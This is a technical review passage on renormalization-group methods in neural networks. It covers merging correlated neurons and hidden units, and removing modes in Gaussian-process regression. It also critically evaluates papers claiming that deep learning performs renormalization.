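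### Merging the most correlated neurons

Neuroscientists have a version of the pairing step for dependent variables. Meshulam and colleagues recorded 1,485 neurons for 40 minutes while a mouse ran along a virtual track, and marked each neuron as active or silent 30 times per second. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Compute the correlation over time between every two neurons.
2. Pair the two most correlated neurons, then the two most correlated among the rest, and so on.
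3. Add the activity within each pair and normalize the sums.
4. Record the distribution and repeat with the sums in place of the neurons.

The variance of a sum of K neurons grows as K if they are independent and as K² if they are perfectly correlated. In the first mouse it grew as K^1.4 up to clusters of 256 neurons, and in two other mice it grew as K^1.56 and K^1.73. Keeping the variance fixed in the first mouse would require dividing the sums by 2^0.7 = 1.62 in each round. Independent contributions with a tail exponent of about 1.4 would need nearly the same divisor, so the divisor alone is not enough to tell correlation from heavy tails.

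A constant exponent of 1.4 means that the two halves of a cluster have a correlation of about 0.32 at every cluster size. This is unusual. If every pair of neurons had the same correlation ρ, for example, the variance would be proportional to K[1 + (K − 1)ρ], which grows roughly as K when K is well below 1/ρ and as K² when K is well above it. The distribution of the nonzero activity also settled into a nearly fixed shape with an exponential tail.

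In a second method, the researchers kept only the combinations of neurons that varied most and rescaled them to variance 1. Even with less than 1% of the combinations left, the distribution was not Gaussian, and halving the number again barely changed it.

They compared these results with data in which they had shifted each neuron's recording by a random amount of time to remove simultaneous correlations. In the shifted data, the variance grew almost exactly as K and the distribution became Gaussian. A simulated network with random connections also gave a Gaussian.

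### Rival explanations for a non-Gaussian limit

Meshulam and colleagues took their result as a hint that the neurons are near a critical point. *The phenomenological renormalization group in neuronal models near criticality* (Nascimento, Castro and Cambrainha, 2025) tests whether the method can detect one by applying it to two simulated networks with known critical points. The activity was far from Gaussian only in a narrow range around the critical point, and shuffled data stayed close to Gaussian throughout.

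The analysis can also give a false positive if the time bins are the wrong length. It records whether each neuron fired in each bin. If the bins are too short for a quiet network, nearly all entries are zero, and the merged distribution has a sharp peak that looks like a non-Gaussian limit. Bins that are too long cause the same problem in a busy network, where nearly all entries are one. Shuffling the data can expose the mistake, because with bins that are far too short, the shuffled data look non-Gaussian as well.

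A different objection is that neurons far from any critical point can give the same results. Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman (2020), in *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems*, simulated 1,024 unconnected neurons. All responded to ten slowly changing random signals, and half also responded to the animal's position. Merging gave a variance exponent of 1.37, close to the measured 1.4, and a non-Gaussian limit. The effect required at least five signals, with at least half of the neurons responding to them. Morrell, Nemenman and Sederberg (2023), in *Neural criticality from effective latent variables*, found that such signals also produce, without fine-tuning, bursts of activity with power-law statistics, another supposed sign of criticality.

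Meshulam and Bialek (2024), in *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*, reply to a related argument, that shared signals explain why the entropy of neural activity appears critical. They know of no model with a few shared signals that reproduces all the measured correlations, and their estimates suggest that the recorded neurons are outside the range where the explanation works. *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* (2025) adds that weakening the correlations by about 20% moves a model of such a population twice as far from criticality. These arguments make the critical explanation more plausible for the hippocampus, but the 2020 simulation still shows that a non-Gaussian limit under merging is not enough to establish criticality.

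### Running the test on a trained network

One can follow two distributions in trained artificial networks. The first is the output distribution at a fixed input over many training runs, which Antognini asked about. The second is the distribution of a single trained network's activity over many inputs, which is the counterpart of a brain recording.

In the first case, choosing the most correlated pairs doesn't help. Hidden unit 17 in one run has no particular relation to hidden unit 17 in another, so all pairs have the same true correlation, and ranking them selects noise. With 1,000 runs at a width of 128, the largest of the 8,128 measured correlations would be about 0.12 by chance alone. It is better to pair units at random, subtract the mean, divide by √K and track the variance and excess kurtosis as K grows. Untrained networks are the baseline. The exchange test described earlier, which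 assembles networks from units of different runs, provides a control in which the units are independent.

| Units from the same run | Exchanged units | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Variance constant, excess kurtosis falls as 1/K | The same | Units are nearly independent |
| Variance changes with K, excess kurtosis goes to zero | Variance constant, excess kurtosis goes to zero | Units are dependent, but the limit is Gaussian |
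| Excess kurtosis levels off away from zero | Excess kurtosis goes to zero | Something differs between runs and affects all units |
| Excess kurtosis stays large | Excess kurtosis stays large | Single units have heavy tails or are rarely active |

A fixed kernel predicts the second row, and the example with two solutions belongs in the third row. Researchers would have to repeat the test at several widths, because excess kurtosis that levels off at one width may still vanish as the width grows.

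In the second setting, correlations over inputs do identify suitable pairs, and the procedure for neurons applies directly. The shuffled control, which permutes the inputs separately for each hidden unit, is not sufficient because all units receive the same inputs. These inputs act like the shared signals in the simulation by Morrell and colleagues. For example, in an untrained ReLU network with a single input number x, every unit with a positive input weight returns a multiple of the positive part of x. These units are perfectly correlated, so the variance of the sum of K of them grows as K². Measuring how much correlation training has added requires a comparison with an untrained network that has the same architecture and inputs.

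If the trained and untrained networks give the same exponent and the same limiting shape, the result reflects the inputs and the architecture. If only the trained network has a non-Gaussian limit, training has created the dependence between units. To show that the trained network is also critical, one would need to vary a setting such as the learning rate and find the non-Gaussian limit only in a narrow range, as Nascimento and colleagues did. If the shuffled data are non-Gaussian too, the units are probably too rarely active for the test to work.

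Shuffling also leaves small chance correlations. *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons* (2026) therefore adds a second control, calculated from each neuron's mean activity under the assumption of exact independence. The equivalent control when merging units is the sum of the variances of the single units in each cluster.

Nobody appears to have run the merging test on a trained artificial network yet. Chen and colleagues merge trained units only once, and they track two coupling strengths rather than a distribution. *ConwayNet* (2026), which studies networks whose hidden units inhibit their neighbours, measures the correlations between 1,000 hidden units on 1,000 test images after every pass through the training data. It links the units in order of correlation and records how quickly they join into one large cluster. One of its controls replaces the inhibition with a simple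 blur of the input and keeps the same training recipe. A merging test could also use this control.

*Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) counts how many strongly correlated partners each unit has. In trained models the counts follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.34, so a few units are strongly correlated with many others. According to the paper, the fraction of strongly correlated pairs should stay the same as networks grow. If so, and if most of these correlations are positive, the variance of the summed activity should grow as K² in wide networks, and dividing the sums by √2 in each round would not keep the variance fixed.

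## Removing the parts of a function that data cannot determine

Some researchers coarse-grain the function that a network computes rather than its hidden units. They average over some of the function's components and work out how the remaining ones change. The earliest work used a rule from particle physics to choose which components to remove.

### Cutoffs on inputs and frequencies

Halverson, Maiti and Stoner (2020), in *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory*, treat a random network as a random function f with probability density proportional to exp(−S). At infinite width, S is quadratic in f, which makes f a Gaussian process. At finite width, they add a term g∫f(x)⁴dx to S and fit its coefficient g, called a coupling, to simulated networks. The integral over all inputs can diverge, so they integrate only over inputs up to a maximum size Λ, called the cutoff.

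Predictions must not depend on Λ, so g has to change with it. Take the ReLU network with one input and Gaussian weights of variance 1. Its kernel is xx′/2 for inputs of the same sign and zero otherwise. To first order, the added term changes the fourth cumulant of the output at x by

−24g ∫ C(x, x′)⁴ dx′ = −0.3 g x⁴Λ⁵.

The true fourth cumulant at width N is 3.75x⁴/N, so g = −12.5/(NΛ⁵), and doubling the cutoff Λ divides the coupling g by 32. By the same argument, a coupling for f⁶ falls as Λ⁻⁷, and Halverson and colleagues neglect it as irrelevant. In their simulations of untrained networks with one hidden layer, one fitted number was enough to correct the Gaussian predictions for both the fourth and sixth moments. But Λ is only the range over which the theorist integrates, so changing it does not change the network.

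Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary (2022), in *Renormalization in the neural network-quantum field theory correspondence*, use σ_W, the standard deviation that sets the size of the network's weights, as a cutoff on frequency (momentum, in the language of physics). Their network has an exponential activation function, normalized so that the kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs, and its random functions rarely oscillate at frequencies much above σ_W. They interpret a change in σ_W as a renormalization flow from one network to another. They predict that the coupling of the f⁴ term varies as σ_W^(4−d) for d-dimensional inputs, and their simulations with σ_W between 1 and 20 agree.

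They ran this test without offsets, where the power law follows from a change of units. A network with weights of size σ_W computes σ_W h(σ_W x), where h is the function that the same random draws give at σ_W = 1. At σ_W = 2, the output at x = 0.5 is exactly twice the output of the unit network at x = 1, with the same excess kurtosis. Changing σ_W rescales the input and output without averaging over anything. *Nonperturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence* (2021) explicitly averages over part of the function and shows that this leads formally to the same flow. It also raises the question of how the space of network inputs differs from ordinary space.

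Neither cutoff depends on what a network has to learn. In *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024) note that the notion of scale "remains quite varied" across this literature, and they use the training data to set the scale instead.

### Which modes the data determine

Howard and colleagues study regression with a Gaussian process, which describes suitably trained networks of infinite width. The data are P inputs drawn from some distribution, each with the value of a target function y(x) plus noise of variance κ. This variance is called the ridge parameter. The larger it is, the more the fitted function may differ from the data. (In this section κ is not a cumulant, and k numbers the modes.)

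A function φ_k is an eigenfunction of the kernel K if averaging K(x, x′)φ_k(x′) over the data distribution gives λ_kφ_k(x) for some number λ_k, the eigenvalue. For example, let x be Gaussian with variance 1 and

K(x, x′) = a xx′ + b(x² − 1)(x′² − 1).

The eigenfunctions are x and x² − 1, so every function from this process is a straight line through the origin plus a multiple of one parabola. In general, f(x) = Σ f_kφ_k(x), where each eigenfunction φ_k is scaled so that its square averages 1. Before training, the coefficients f_k are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance equal to the eigenvalue λ_k. Eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues therefore make up most of a random function.

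When P and κ are both large, the modes separate. The data then act on each mode like a single measurement of its target coefficient y_k with noise variance κ/P. Combining this measurement with the initial variance λ_k gives an average learned coefficient of

f̄_k = y_k λ_k/(λ_k + κ/P).

The fraction in front of y_k is the share of the mode that the network learns. The remaining initial variance is λ_k times one minus this share.

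Kernels on real data often have eigenvalues that fall as a power of k, λ_k = k^−(1+α), where α is unrelated to the tail exponent of earlier sections. The network then learns half of mode

k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)).

For α = 1 and P/κ = 10⁴, this is mode 100.

| Mode | Eigenvalue λ_k | Pλ_k/κ | Share learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 100 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1% |

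The formula and the table show that the network copies the modes with Pλ_k much larger than κ. Peraza Coppola and colleagues use the same formula but write in one place that the network copies the modes with Pλ_k much smaller than κ.

### Unlearned modes act as noise

At smaller P and κ, the unlearned modes affect the learned ones. Each data value includes contributions from all modes, and those from the high modes cannot be distinguished from random error. Fitting a Gaussian process to the data uses the P × P matrix of kernel values between training inputs, with κ added to each diagonal entry. The modes above some k add the sum of their eigenvalues, on average, to each diagonal entry, and much less to the others. For λ_k = 1/k² and the modes above 1,000, the typical off-diagonal contribution is about 2% of the diagonal one, so leaving out these modes and raising κ by 0.001, the sum of their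 eigenvalues, gives almost the same fit.

Howard and colleagues turn this into a renormalization procedure. They average over all possible datasets with the replica trick, which replaces the average of a logarithm by a calculation with M copies of the system and then lets M go to zero. They also assume that the values φ_k(x) at a random input x are Gaussian. Then they average over a thin shell of the highest modes, whose eigenvalues add up to δc. If δc is much smaller than κ, the remaining modes follow a Gaussian process regression of the same form, with κ + δc in place of κ. Repeating the step gives

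κ_c = κ + c,

where c is the sum of all eigenvalues removed so far.

The calculation breaks down when the largest eigenvalue in the next shell is comparable to κ_c. There is reason to stop much earlier, at the first mode that the data determine, where λ_k = κ_c/P. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025), which reviews the procedure, adds that the squared target coefficient of a removed mode must also be small compared with the ridge parameter.

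Consider two cases with P/κ = 10⁴, where the correction matters only in the second. Both use λ_k = 1/k², as before. With κ = 1 and 10,000 data points, removing all modes above 100 raises the ridge parameter to 1.01, and the table above hardly changes. With κ = 0.001 and ten data points, the uncorrected formula predicts that the network learns half of mode 100, although ten numbers cannot determine a hundred coefficients. Removing the modes above 10 raises the ridge parameter from 0.001 to 0.096. The share learned of mode 10 is then 51%, so the procedure stops there, and ten data points determine about ten modes.

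This is an estimate because it uses a sharp threshold. Howard and colleagues compare their theory with an earlier one that adds λ_k times the unlearned share of mode k to κ for every mode, including the partly learned ones. For the ten data points, the earlier theory gives a ridge parameter of 0.23, and the point at which a mode is half learned falls between modes 6 and 7.

### When the noise depends on the input

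Howard and colleagues use a kernel with eigenfunctions x and x² − 1 to show what changes when the Gaussian assumption fails. It fails here because x completely determines x² − 1. The unlearned eigenfunction x² − 1 adds noise of variance b(x² − 1)² at input x, which is zero at x = 1, 9b at x = 2 and 64b at x = 3. The ridge parameter becomes a function of x, so training points far from the origin count less.

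They take as the target x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x, whose average product with both eigenfunctions is zero. The standard theory predicts that the network learns nothing. But beyond x ≈ 2.9 the target is positive and rises steeply, and those points now carry less weight, so the best straight line has a slightly negative slope. To leading order this slope is

−(120b/κ) × a/(a + κ/P).

For the values Howard and colleagues use, κ = 400, P = 100 and b = 0.1, the effect lies between 0 and −0.03. When they averaged regressions over many random sets of 100 points, the result was almost zero with b = 0 and followed the predicted trend with positive b. The effect has to be small here because the single removed mode must be both unlearned and much weaker than the noise. In general, they find that the ridge parameter gains an input-dependent weight whenever the squares of removed and remaining eigenfunctions are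 correlated.

### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how the error falls as the amount of data grows. The error is well approximated by the sum of the squared target coefficients of the unlearned modes. If the target follows the same power law as the kernel, y_k² = k^−(1+α), the modes above k contribute an error proportional to k^−α.

With strong noise, the threshold is k_P, which grows as P^(1/(1+α)), so the error falls as P^−(α/(1+α)). Without noise (κ = 0), the ridge parameter is the sum of the removed eigenvalues, which is about k^−α/α for the modes above k. Setting this equal to Pλ_k gives a threshold at k = αP. The number of learned modes is then proportional to the number of data points, and the error falls as P^−α. For α = 1, a hundred times more data reduces the error tenfold with strong noise and a hundredfold without noise.

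Others had already found the exponent for the noiseless case from an exact solution of the self-consistent theory, so the agreement is a check on the method. Howard and colleagues note that their approximation is at the edge of its validity in this case, because the ridge parameter and the error are of similar size. It gives the right power of P but the wrong constant. For α = 1, it puts the half-learned mode at P, while the self-consistent theory puts it at about 0.64P.

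### Adding the rescaling step

Howard and colleagues remove modes but do not rescale. Each step leaves a function with fewer modes, so no distribution can stay unchanged, and the terms "relevant" and "irrelevant" have no definite meaning. Peraza Coppola and colleagues add the rescaling step. They consider wide networks trained by Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with weight decay and random noise added at every step. Training continues until the distribution of the weights stops changing. At infinite width, the outputs then follow the same Gaussian process regression, with the strength of the training noise as the ridge parameter κ.

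They assume power laws for the kernel, λ_k = k^−(1+α), and for the target, y_k² = k^−(1+β), and they start with modes 1 to Λ. One round has two parts:

1. Average over the modes from Λ/ℓ to Λ, where ℓ is a number above 1.
2. Multiply the number of each remaining mode by ℓ, so that the highest is Λ again, and divide its coefficient by ℓ^((1+β)/2).

The divisor has the same role as √2 in the merging of hidden units, but it preserves the target. With Λ = 1,000 and ℓ = 2, mode 500 becomes mode 1,000, and its target coefficient shrinks to the value the old mode 1,000 had.

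Without interactions between modes, a round multiplies P/κ by ℓ^(1+α). For α = 1 and ℓ = 2, P/κ grows from 10⁴ to 4 × 10⁴, and the half-learned mode moves from 100 to 200, as the relabelling requires. P/κ is therefore relevant. A round also multiplies the exponent of the probability density by an overall factor of ℓ^(β−α−1), which changes the size of the fluctuations unless β = 1 + α. The procedure ends when the highest remaining mode is half learned, at

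ℓ_P = Λ/k_P,

which is 10 in this example. Apart from the overall factor, the fixed point is the distribution with P/κ = 0 and no interactions, a Gaussian process with a power-law kernel that no data have influenced.

### An interaction between modes

To leave the Gaussian case, Peraza Coppola and colleagues add a fourth-power term to the training loss, (κU/3)Σ(y − f)⁴, summed over the training points. It penalizes large errors more strongly when U is positive. Written in modes, it adds to the exponent of the probability density a term of about

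−PU [Σ (f_k − y_k)²]².

This form assumes that averages of products of four eigenfunctions behave as they would for independent Gaussian variables, so only products whose eigenfunctions match up in pairs have nonzero averages. This assumption was checked on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. A finite width produces a similar term. For a linear network with one hidden layer, U is negative and of order 1/N.

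Removing a mode now changes the ridge parameter for the others. In the original, unscaled variables, their equations amount to

1/κ → 1/κ + 4U(d_k² + c_k),

where d_k is the average error in the removed mode and c_k its variance. The interaction with U > 0 thus lowers the ridge parameter and makes the network fit the data more closely, whereas the sampling effect that Howard and colleagues calculate raises it.

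For unlearned modes, d_k² is close to k^−(1+β) and c_k is close to k^−(1+α). The modes above k therefore contribute about k^−β/β through their average errors and about k^−α/α through their fluctuations. These two contributions grow at different rates as one removes more modes, so the interaction has no single scaling exponent.

In most theories of magnets, a coupling grows as ℓ^γ, where γ is its scaling dimension. Interactions in those theories act between neighbouring points in space and have the same strength everywhere. The interaction between modes has neither property. The modes are also discrete, so after a round of renormalization with ℓ = 2 they occupy only the even numbers. Peraza Coppola and colleagues handle this by treating the mode index k as continuous. That works for average errors, which vary smoothly with k, but fluctuations are independent between modes and lose a factor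 of ℓ.

They replace the scaling dimension with a scaling interval. For this interaction the interval runs from 2β − 1 to 2β, which they derive for β = 1 + α. With α = 1 and β = 2 it runs from 3 to 4, so doubling ℓ multiplies the effect of U by 8 to 16. An interaction is relevant if its interval lies above zero and irrelevant if it lies below. If the interval contains zero, the rule cannot classify the interaction. Their tests use α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, for which the formula gives an interval from −0.4 to 0.6. The interaction is relevant there too, but showing this requires going back to the sums k^−β/β and k^−α/α, which both grow as k falls.

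### The Gaussian fixed point at large amounts of data

The interaction grows in every round, but its effect goes to zero as the amount of data grows. More data raises k_P, so the procedure needs fewer rounds to reach a learned mode. With α = 1 and Λ = 1,000, raising P/κ from 10⁴ to 250,000 moves k_P from 100 to 500, and ℓ_P falls from 10 to 2. The modes above the threshold contribute only k_P^−β/β and k_P^−α/α, which both go to zero as P grows. Two networks with different values of U therefore become more alike with more data and approach the Gaussian process. Peraza Coppola and colleagues present this as a form of universality.

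It requires β to be positive. If β is negative, the squared target coefficients y_k² fall more slowly than 1/k, so their sum over high modes diverges. The interaction then becomes stronger towards higher modes, and the Gaussian fixed point is unstable. They note that this fits a separate result on two-layer linear networks, where feature learning changes how fast the error falls during training only for targets with negative β.

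Their equations have no counterpart of the Wilson–Fisher fixed point, the non-Gaussian fixed point that describes many magnets at the critical temperature. That fixed point exists because averaging over fluctuations weakens the coupling just enough to cancel its growth from rescaling. For neural networks, the weakening term fades as ℓ increases, so the effect of rescaling always dominates eventually.

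### Numerical tests

Peraza Coppola and colleagues tested the theory on a weighted sum of the inputs, with no hidden layer, trained on artificial data with α = 0.2, β = 0.3 and U = 0.05. They ran the noisy training for 50 million steps and measured the average and variance of the error in each mode. The renormalized theory predicted both more accurately than either a Gaussian process without the interaction or a first-order correction in U. Its largest deviations were near the threshold between learned and unlearned modes.

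The test uses 1,000 data points and κ = 3.98, which puts k_P at 100. Solving the equations down to that mode lowers the ridge parameter to about 2.5 and raises the share of mode 100 that the network learns from 50% to about 61%. So the interaction has a large effect in this test, even at U = 0.05.

In a further test, they compared training on 1,000 points with training on 500. With κ and U unchanged, the errors were larger on the smaller set. They then removed the upper 500 modes of the larger system and trained on 500 points with the resulting parameters. The average errors of the remaining modes matched those of the larger system, apart from the expected factor of √P.

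Some of this success follows from the strong-noise approximation itself, in which the data enter only through P/κ. Without the interaction, halving both P and κ would leave the errors unchanged, which would mean κ = 1.99. The equations with the interaction give about 1.66, and the renormalization calculation is needed only for this difference. Peraza Coppola and colleagues themselves call the exercise an artificial form of hyperparameter transfer, the practice of tuning training settings on a small system and converting them for a large one.

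They also derive learning curves. For the Gaussian process, the loss per data point is the sum of a term from the average errors, which falls as P^−(β/(1+α)), and a term from the fluctuations, which falls as P^−(α/(1+α)). At the test values, these terms fall as P^−1/4 and P^−1/6. The corrections from the interaction fall faster, but their size relative to the Gaussian terms also shrinks only as P^−1/4 and P^−1/6. At the slower rate, halving the relative correction takes 64 times as much data. At U = 0.05, their simple power-law formula matches the full equations only above about a million data points. A learning curve measured over a realistic range could thus have a different slope from the Gaussian one even though the Gaussian process is the correct limit. They checked the learning curves by comparing the simple formula with the full equations, not by training networks at many values of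 P.

The theory of Peraza Coppola and colleagues averages over datasets in a way that leaves out the sampling noise described by Howard and colleagues. Their tests could not show the effect of this omission, because the artificial data had exactly the prescribed eigenvalues on the training points. With randomly sampled data, the omission could matter. If the eigenvalues continued as k^−1.2 for all k, removing the modes above 100 would raise κ from 3.98 to about 6.0, while the interaction lowers it to 2.5. The theory also does not distinguish error on training data from error on new data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues name both points as the next step.

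### Comparison with merging hidden units

| | Merging hidden units in pairs | Removing modes |
|---|---|---|
| What a round removes | The difference between the two contributions in each pair | The components of the function with the smallest eigenvalues |
| What stays the same | The network's output | The distribution of the remaining components |
| Rescaling | Divide by √2, which keeps the variance | Multiply mode numbers by ℓ and divide coefficients by ℓ^((1+β)/2), which keeps the target |
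| What sets the number of rounds | The width | The amount of data relative to the noise |
| Departure from the Gaussian | Shrinks in every round | Grows in every round |
| What it predicts | The output distribution of untrained networks at a given width | The error of trained networks for a given amount of data |

Both procedures have a Gaussian limit. The first reaches it as the network gets wider, which adds rounds of merging. The second reaches it as the amount of data increases, which leaves fewer rounds of mode removal in which the interaction can grow. A departure from the Gaussian that disappears in the limit of interest can therefore be "irrelevant" in the first procedure and "relevant" in the second.

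Unlike merging, removing modes discards part of the function. If the target has a large coefficient in a mode that the data cannot determine, the network will not learn that coefficient, and adjusting the ridge parameter cannot recover it.

The two calculations are connected through the coupling U. For an untrained network, merging hidden units shows that the departure from a Gaussian process is of order 1/N, and a finite width contributes a term of the same order to U. One could in principle calculate the starting value of U from the width, then track how U changes as modes are removed to predict how the width affects the error after training. The tests so far do not cover this combination, because they used a positive U from a modified loss function, while the finite-width term for a linear network is negative.

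## Judging claims that a network performs renormalization

Merging hidden units, removing modes, and computing the layer recursion of Roberts and Yaida are calculations that a theorist performs on a network. Some papers go further and claim that a network's layers, or its training, themselves perform renormalization, and that this explains why deep learning works.

### Six questions

1. Which variables does the procedure merge, and by what rule? Having fewer outputs than inputs is not enough, because every summary has that property.
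2. Is there a rescaling step? Without one, the eigenvalues depend on an arbitrary choice of units.
3. Does the map return to the space it started from? Otherwise one cannot apply the same map again.
4. Does the paper show a fixed point, by calculation or by measurement?
5. Does it predict eigenvalues or exponents from the map and then measure them separately?
6. Would a control give the same picture? Good controls are an untrained network, a network trained on scrambled data, and a system that nobody would call a renormalization.

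The first three follow a definition that Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, take from statistical physics. They require a set of random variables, a coarse-graining operation, and an energy function that keeps its form while only its parameters change. (The probability of a state is proportional to exp(−H), where H is its energy.) They illustrate it with a toy model of images, in which φ is the brightness at each point and H is the integral over the image of

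y₀φ² + y₁(∇φ)² + y₂(∇²φ)² + …

Replacing each block of b × b pixels by its average multiplies yᵢ by b^(2−2i). For b = 2 the factors are 4, 1, 1/4 and 1/16, so after a few rounds only y₀ and y₁ matter. This example has a merging rule, a repeatable map, a fixed point (every parameter zero except y₁) and well-defined eigenvalues. However, the averaging here acts on the images, and a network would still have to learn it.

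### Stacked Boltzmann machines

The best-known claim comes from Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*. They use a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines. Each machine is a probability model with visible units v, which hold the data, and hidden units h, all equal to ±1. The probability of a joint state is proportional to exp(−E(v, h)), where E couples visible units to hidden units but not units within the same layer. Training adjusts the weights until the model's distribution of v resembles that of the data. The hidden units then serve as data for the next machine in the stack.

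On the physics side is a method of Kadanoff's. It starts from spins v with energy H(v), couples them to a smaller number of new spins h through a function T(v, h), and sums over the old spins:

exp(−H′(h)) = Σ_v exp(T(v, h) − H(v)).

Mehta and Schwab set T = H − E. The exponent on the right becomes −E, so H′ is exactly the energy function of the machine's hidden units. As they point out, this identity holds for every choice of E, so it holds whether or not the machine summarises its data well.

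Mehta and Schwab's first example is a chain of spins in which neighbours interact with strength J. Summing over every second spin leaves a chain of the same kind with a new strength J′, where tanh J′ = (tanh J)². Starting from J = 1, the strength falls to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013 in four rounds, towards the fixed point J = 0. This is a real renormalization, but they built the matching network by hand rather than training it.

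In their second example, Mehta and Schwab did train a network, on samples of a 40 × 40 Ising magnet slightly above its critical temperature. Its layers had 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units. After training, each hidden unit connected mainly to one patch of the layer below, and the patches covered more of the original grid at each level. They call it surprising that these blocks emerge from training.

Mehta and Schwab partly built in their result by using a penalty that drives weights to zero. Their appendix explains that they set its strength so that units could not connect to everything. Once connections are local, the patches of spins that units depend on grow from layer to layer almost automatically. The penalty does not explain why a unit's few connections go to neighbouring spins, which must come from the data, where neighbours tend to agree. Mehta and Schwab did not measure any exponent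 or the coupling between hidden units, which renormalization predicts. Each layer also has its own weights, so the network does not repeat a single map, and a fixed point of such a map is not defined.

### The objection and the reply

Kadanoff's method chooses T so that coarse-graining leaves the free energy unchanged. The free energy is −log Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−H) over all states. Lin and Tegmark objected in the first version of their paper that this one number does not determine a distribution. For example, a single spin v with H = 0 has two states of weight 1 each, so Z = 2. If we couple v to a hidden spin so that the joint states with v = +1 have total weight 1.5 and those with v = −1 have total weight 0.5, Z is still 2, but v is +1 in 75% of cases instead of 50%.

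Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, agreed that the free energy is not enough and said they had never claimed otherwise. According to them, the mapping rests on a stronger requirement, the trace condition:

Σ_h exp(T(v, h)) = 1 for every v.

The sums in the example are 1.5 and 0.5, which violates the condition, and Mehta and Schwab show that Lin and Tegmark's counterexample violates it too. They admit that their 2014 paper wrongly presented the two requirements as equivalent, which may have caused the misunderstanding.

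The reply is correct, but it makes the mapping less informative. The trace condition makes exp(T) the conditional probability of h given v, and every rule for choosing h from v defines such a probability. A rule that ignores the data and sets each hidden unit by tossing a coin satisfies the condition exactly. De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2020), in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, make the same point with a joint distribution that satisfies all the equations of the mapping even though its hidden and visible units are independent. A trained machine satisfies the condition only approximately. Training minimizes the relative entropy between the data and the model, while Kadanoff's method minimizes a difference in free energy, and Mehta and Schwab acknowledge that these are different approximations.

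Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick have a second objection, which the reply does not address. Renormalization requires someone to say in advance which features matter, usually the large-scale ones. To predict whether a liquid will burn a finger, one can discard everything about its molecules except the temperature, but only because the question is known. They therefore compare renormalization to supervised learning, in which the training data come with the right answers, whereas Boltzmann machines learn without them. This difference matters little for magnets, since physicists want the large-scale features. But photographs of a cat and a dog may differ mainly in small details, which averaging over blocks of pixels would remove.

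### Tests on a magnet

De Mello Koch and colleagues went on to compare trained machines with the known properties of the two-dimensional Ising magnet.

Their first test was of a procedure from other researchers, who pass a spin pattern from the visible units to the hidden ones and back many times. The patterns seemed to approach those of a magnet at the critical temperature. De Mello Koch and colleagues trained a machine with 100 visible and 81 hidden units on 1.2 million patterns at 60 temperatures. At the critical point, the correlation between two spins at distance r should fall as r^(−1/4), so doubling the distance lowers it by only 16%. After 26 passes the patterns reproduced this law closely. They then looked at the product of each spin with its neighbours. The correlations of this product should fall as r^(−2), but the fitted exponent never settled. The patterns therefore match a critical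 magnet at large scales but not at small ones.

Renormalization would also move patterns that are slightly off the critical temperature further away from it, whereas the passes move them towards it. The number of spins stays at 100 throughout, so the passes don't merge spins as coarse-graining does.

The second test asks whether the layers of a stack act like rounds of block averaging. De Mello Koch and colleagues trained two machines in sequence on critical patterns, going from 1,024 units to 256 to 64, and mapped the correlation between each hidden unit and every visible spin. Block averaging produces one bright spot per hidden unit, and most of the trained units showed similar spots. The training equations contain no penalty on the weights, so this locality does not depend on the penalty Mehta and Schwab used. For comparison, they ran the same analysis on artificial maps. White noise and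 fine checkerboards gave curves different from the trained network's, but a checkerboard with squares half as wide as the grid gave a similar one.

However, bright spots are weak evidence of averaging. In a critical magnet, the correlation between neighbouring spins is 0.71, so a hidden unit that copies only one visible spin would also have a bright spot around it. A better control would be a network that copies randomly chosen spins.

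The third test uses temperature, which De Mello Koch and colleagues expected to roughly double in every round. They reported about 2.3, 4.8 and 11 for three rounds of ordinary block averaging. Strictly, the quantity that doubles near the critical point is the distance from the critical temperature, which is 2.269 in their units. A pattern exactly at 2.269 should stay there, and a colder one should get colder. In a stack of three trained machines, inputs at 2.0 and at 2.269 both jumped to a high temperature in the first layer and then stayed there. For inputs at 2.7, the third layer was colder than the second. By the stricter rule, the mismatch is worse than they say, because the input at 2.0 moved in the wrong direction.

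They still call their results encouraging and think the relationship deserves further study. The correlation maps support that assessment for locality, but the stack fails the temperature test, the only test that checks what happens from one layer to the next.

### Relative entropy and training time

Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *Towards quantifying information flows*, used relative entropy to compare renormalization with neural networks. For Ising models, they calculated it between the original distribution and the distribution after each round of removing spins, and for random networks, between the first layer and each later one. In both cases it rose steadily and levelled off at a value that depends on the parameters.

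A much simpler system, in which no variables merge, has the same curve. Suppose a coin shows heads with probability 0.9, and at each step someone turns it over with probability 0.1. The relative entropy between the first distribution and the later ones is 0.025 after one step, 0.068 after two and 0.19 after five, and it levels off at 0.37. Erdmenger and colleagues also report that the relative entropy shows no change at the critical points of either system, so it does not reveal the feature that renormalization detects best. They describe the link between networks and renormalization as a structural analogy that holds for any hierarchical probability model, and add that it does not explain how networks learn.

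Another group of papers identifies renormalization with training instead of depth. *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group* (2022) considers a network trained on a chain of Ising spins. It defines a coupling for the network's output and proves that this coupling goes to zero during training, as the chain's coupling J does when one removes spins. But J = 0 only means that the units are independent. Any process that destroys correlations, such as replacing the spins one by one with coin tosses, also ends there.

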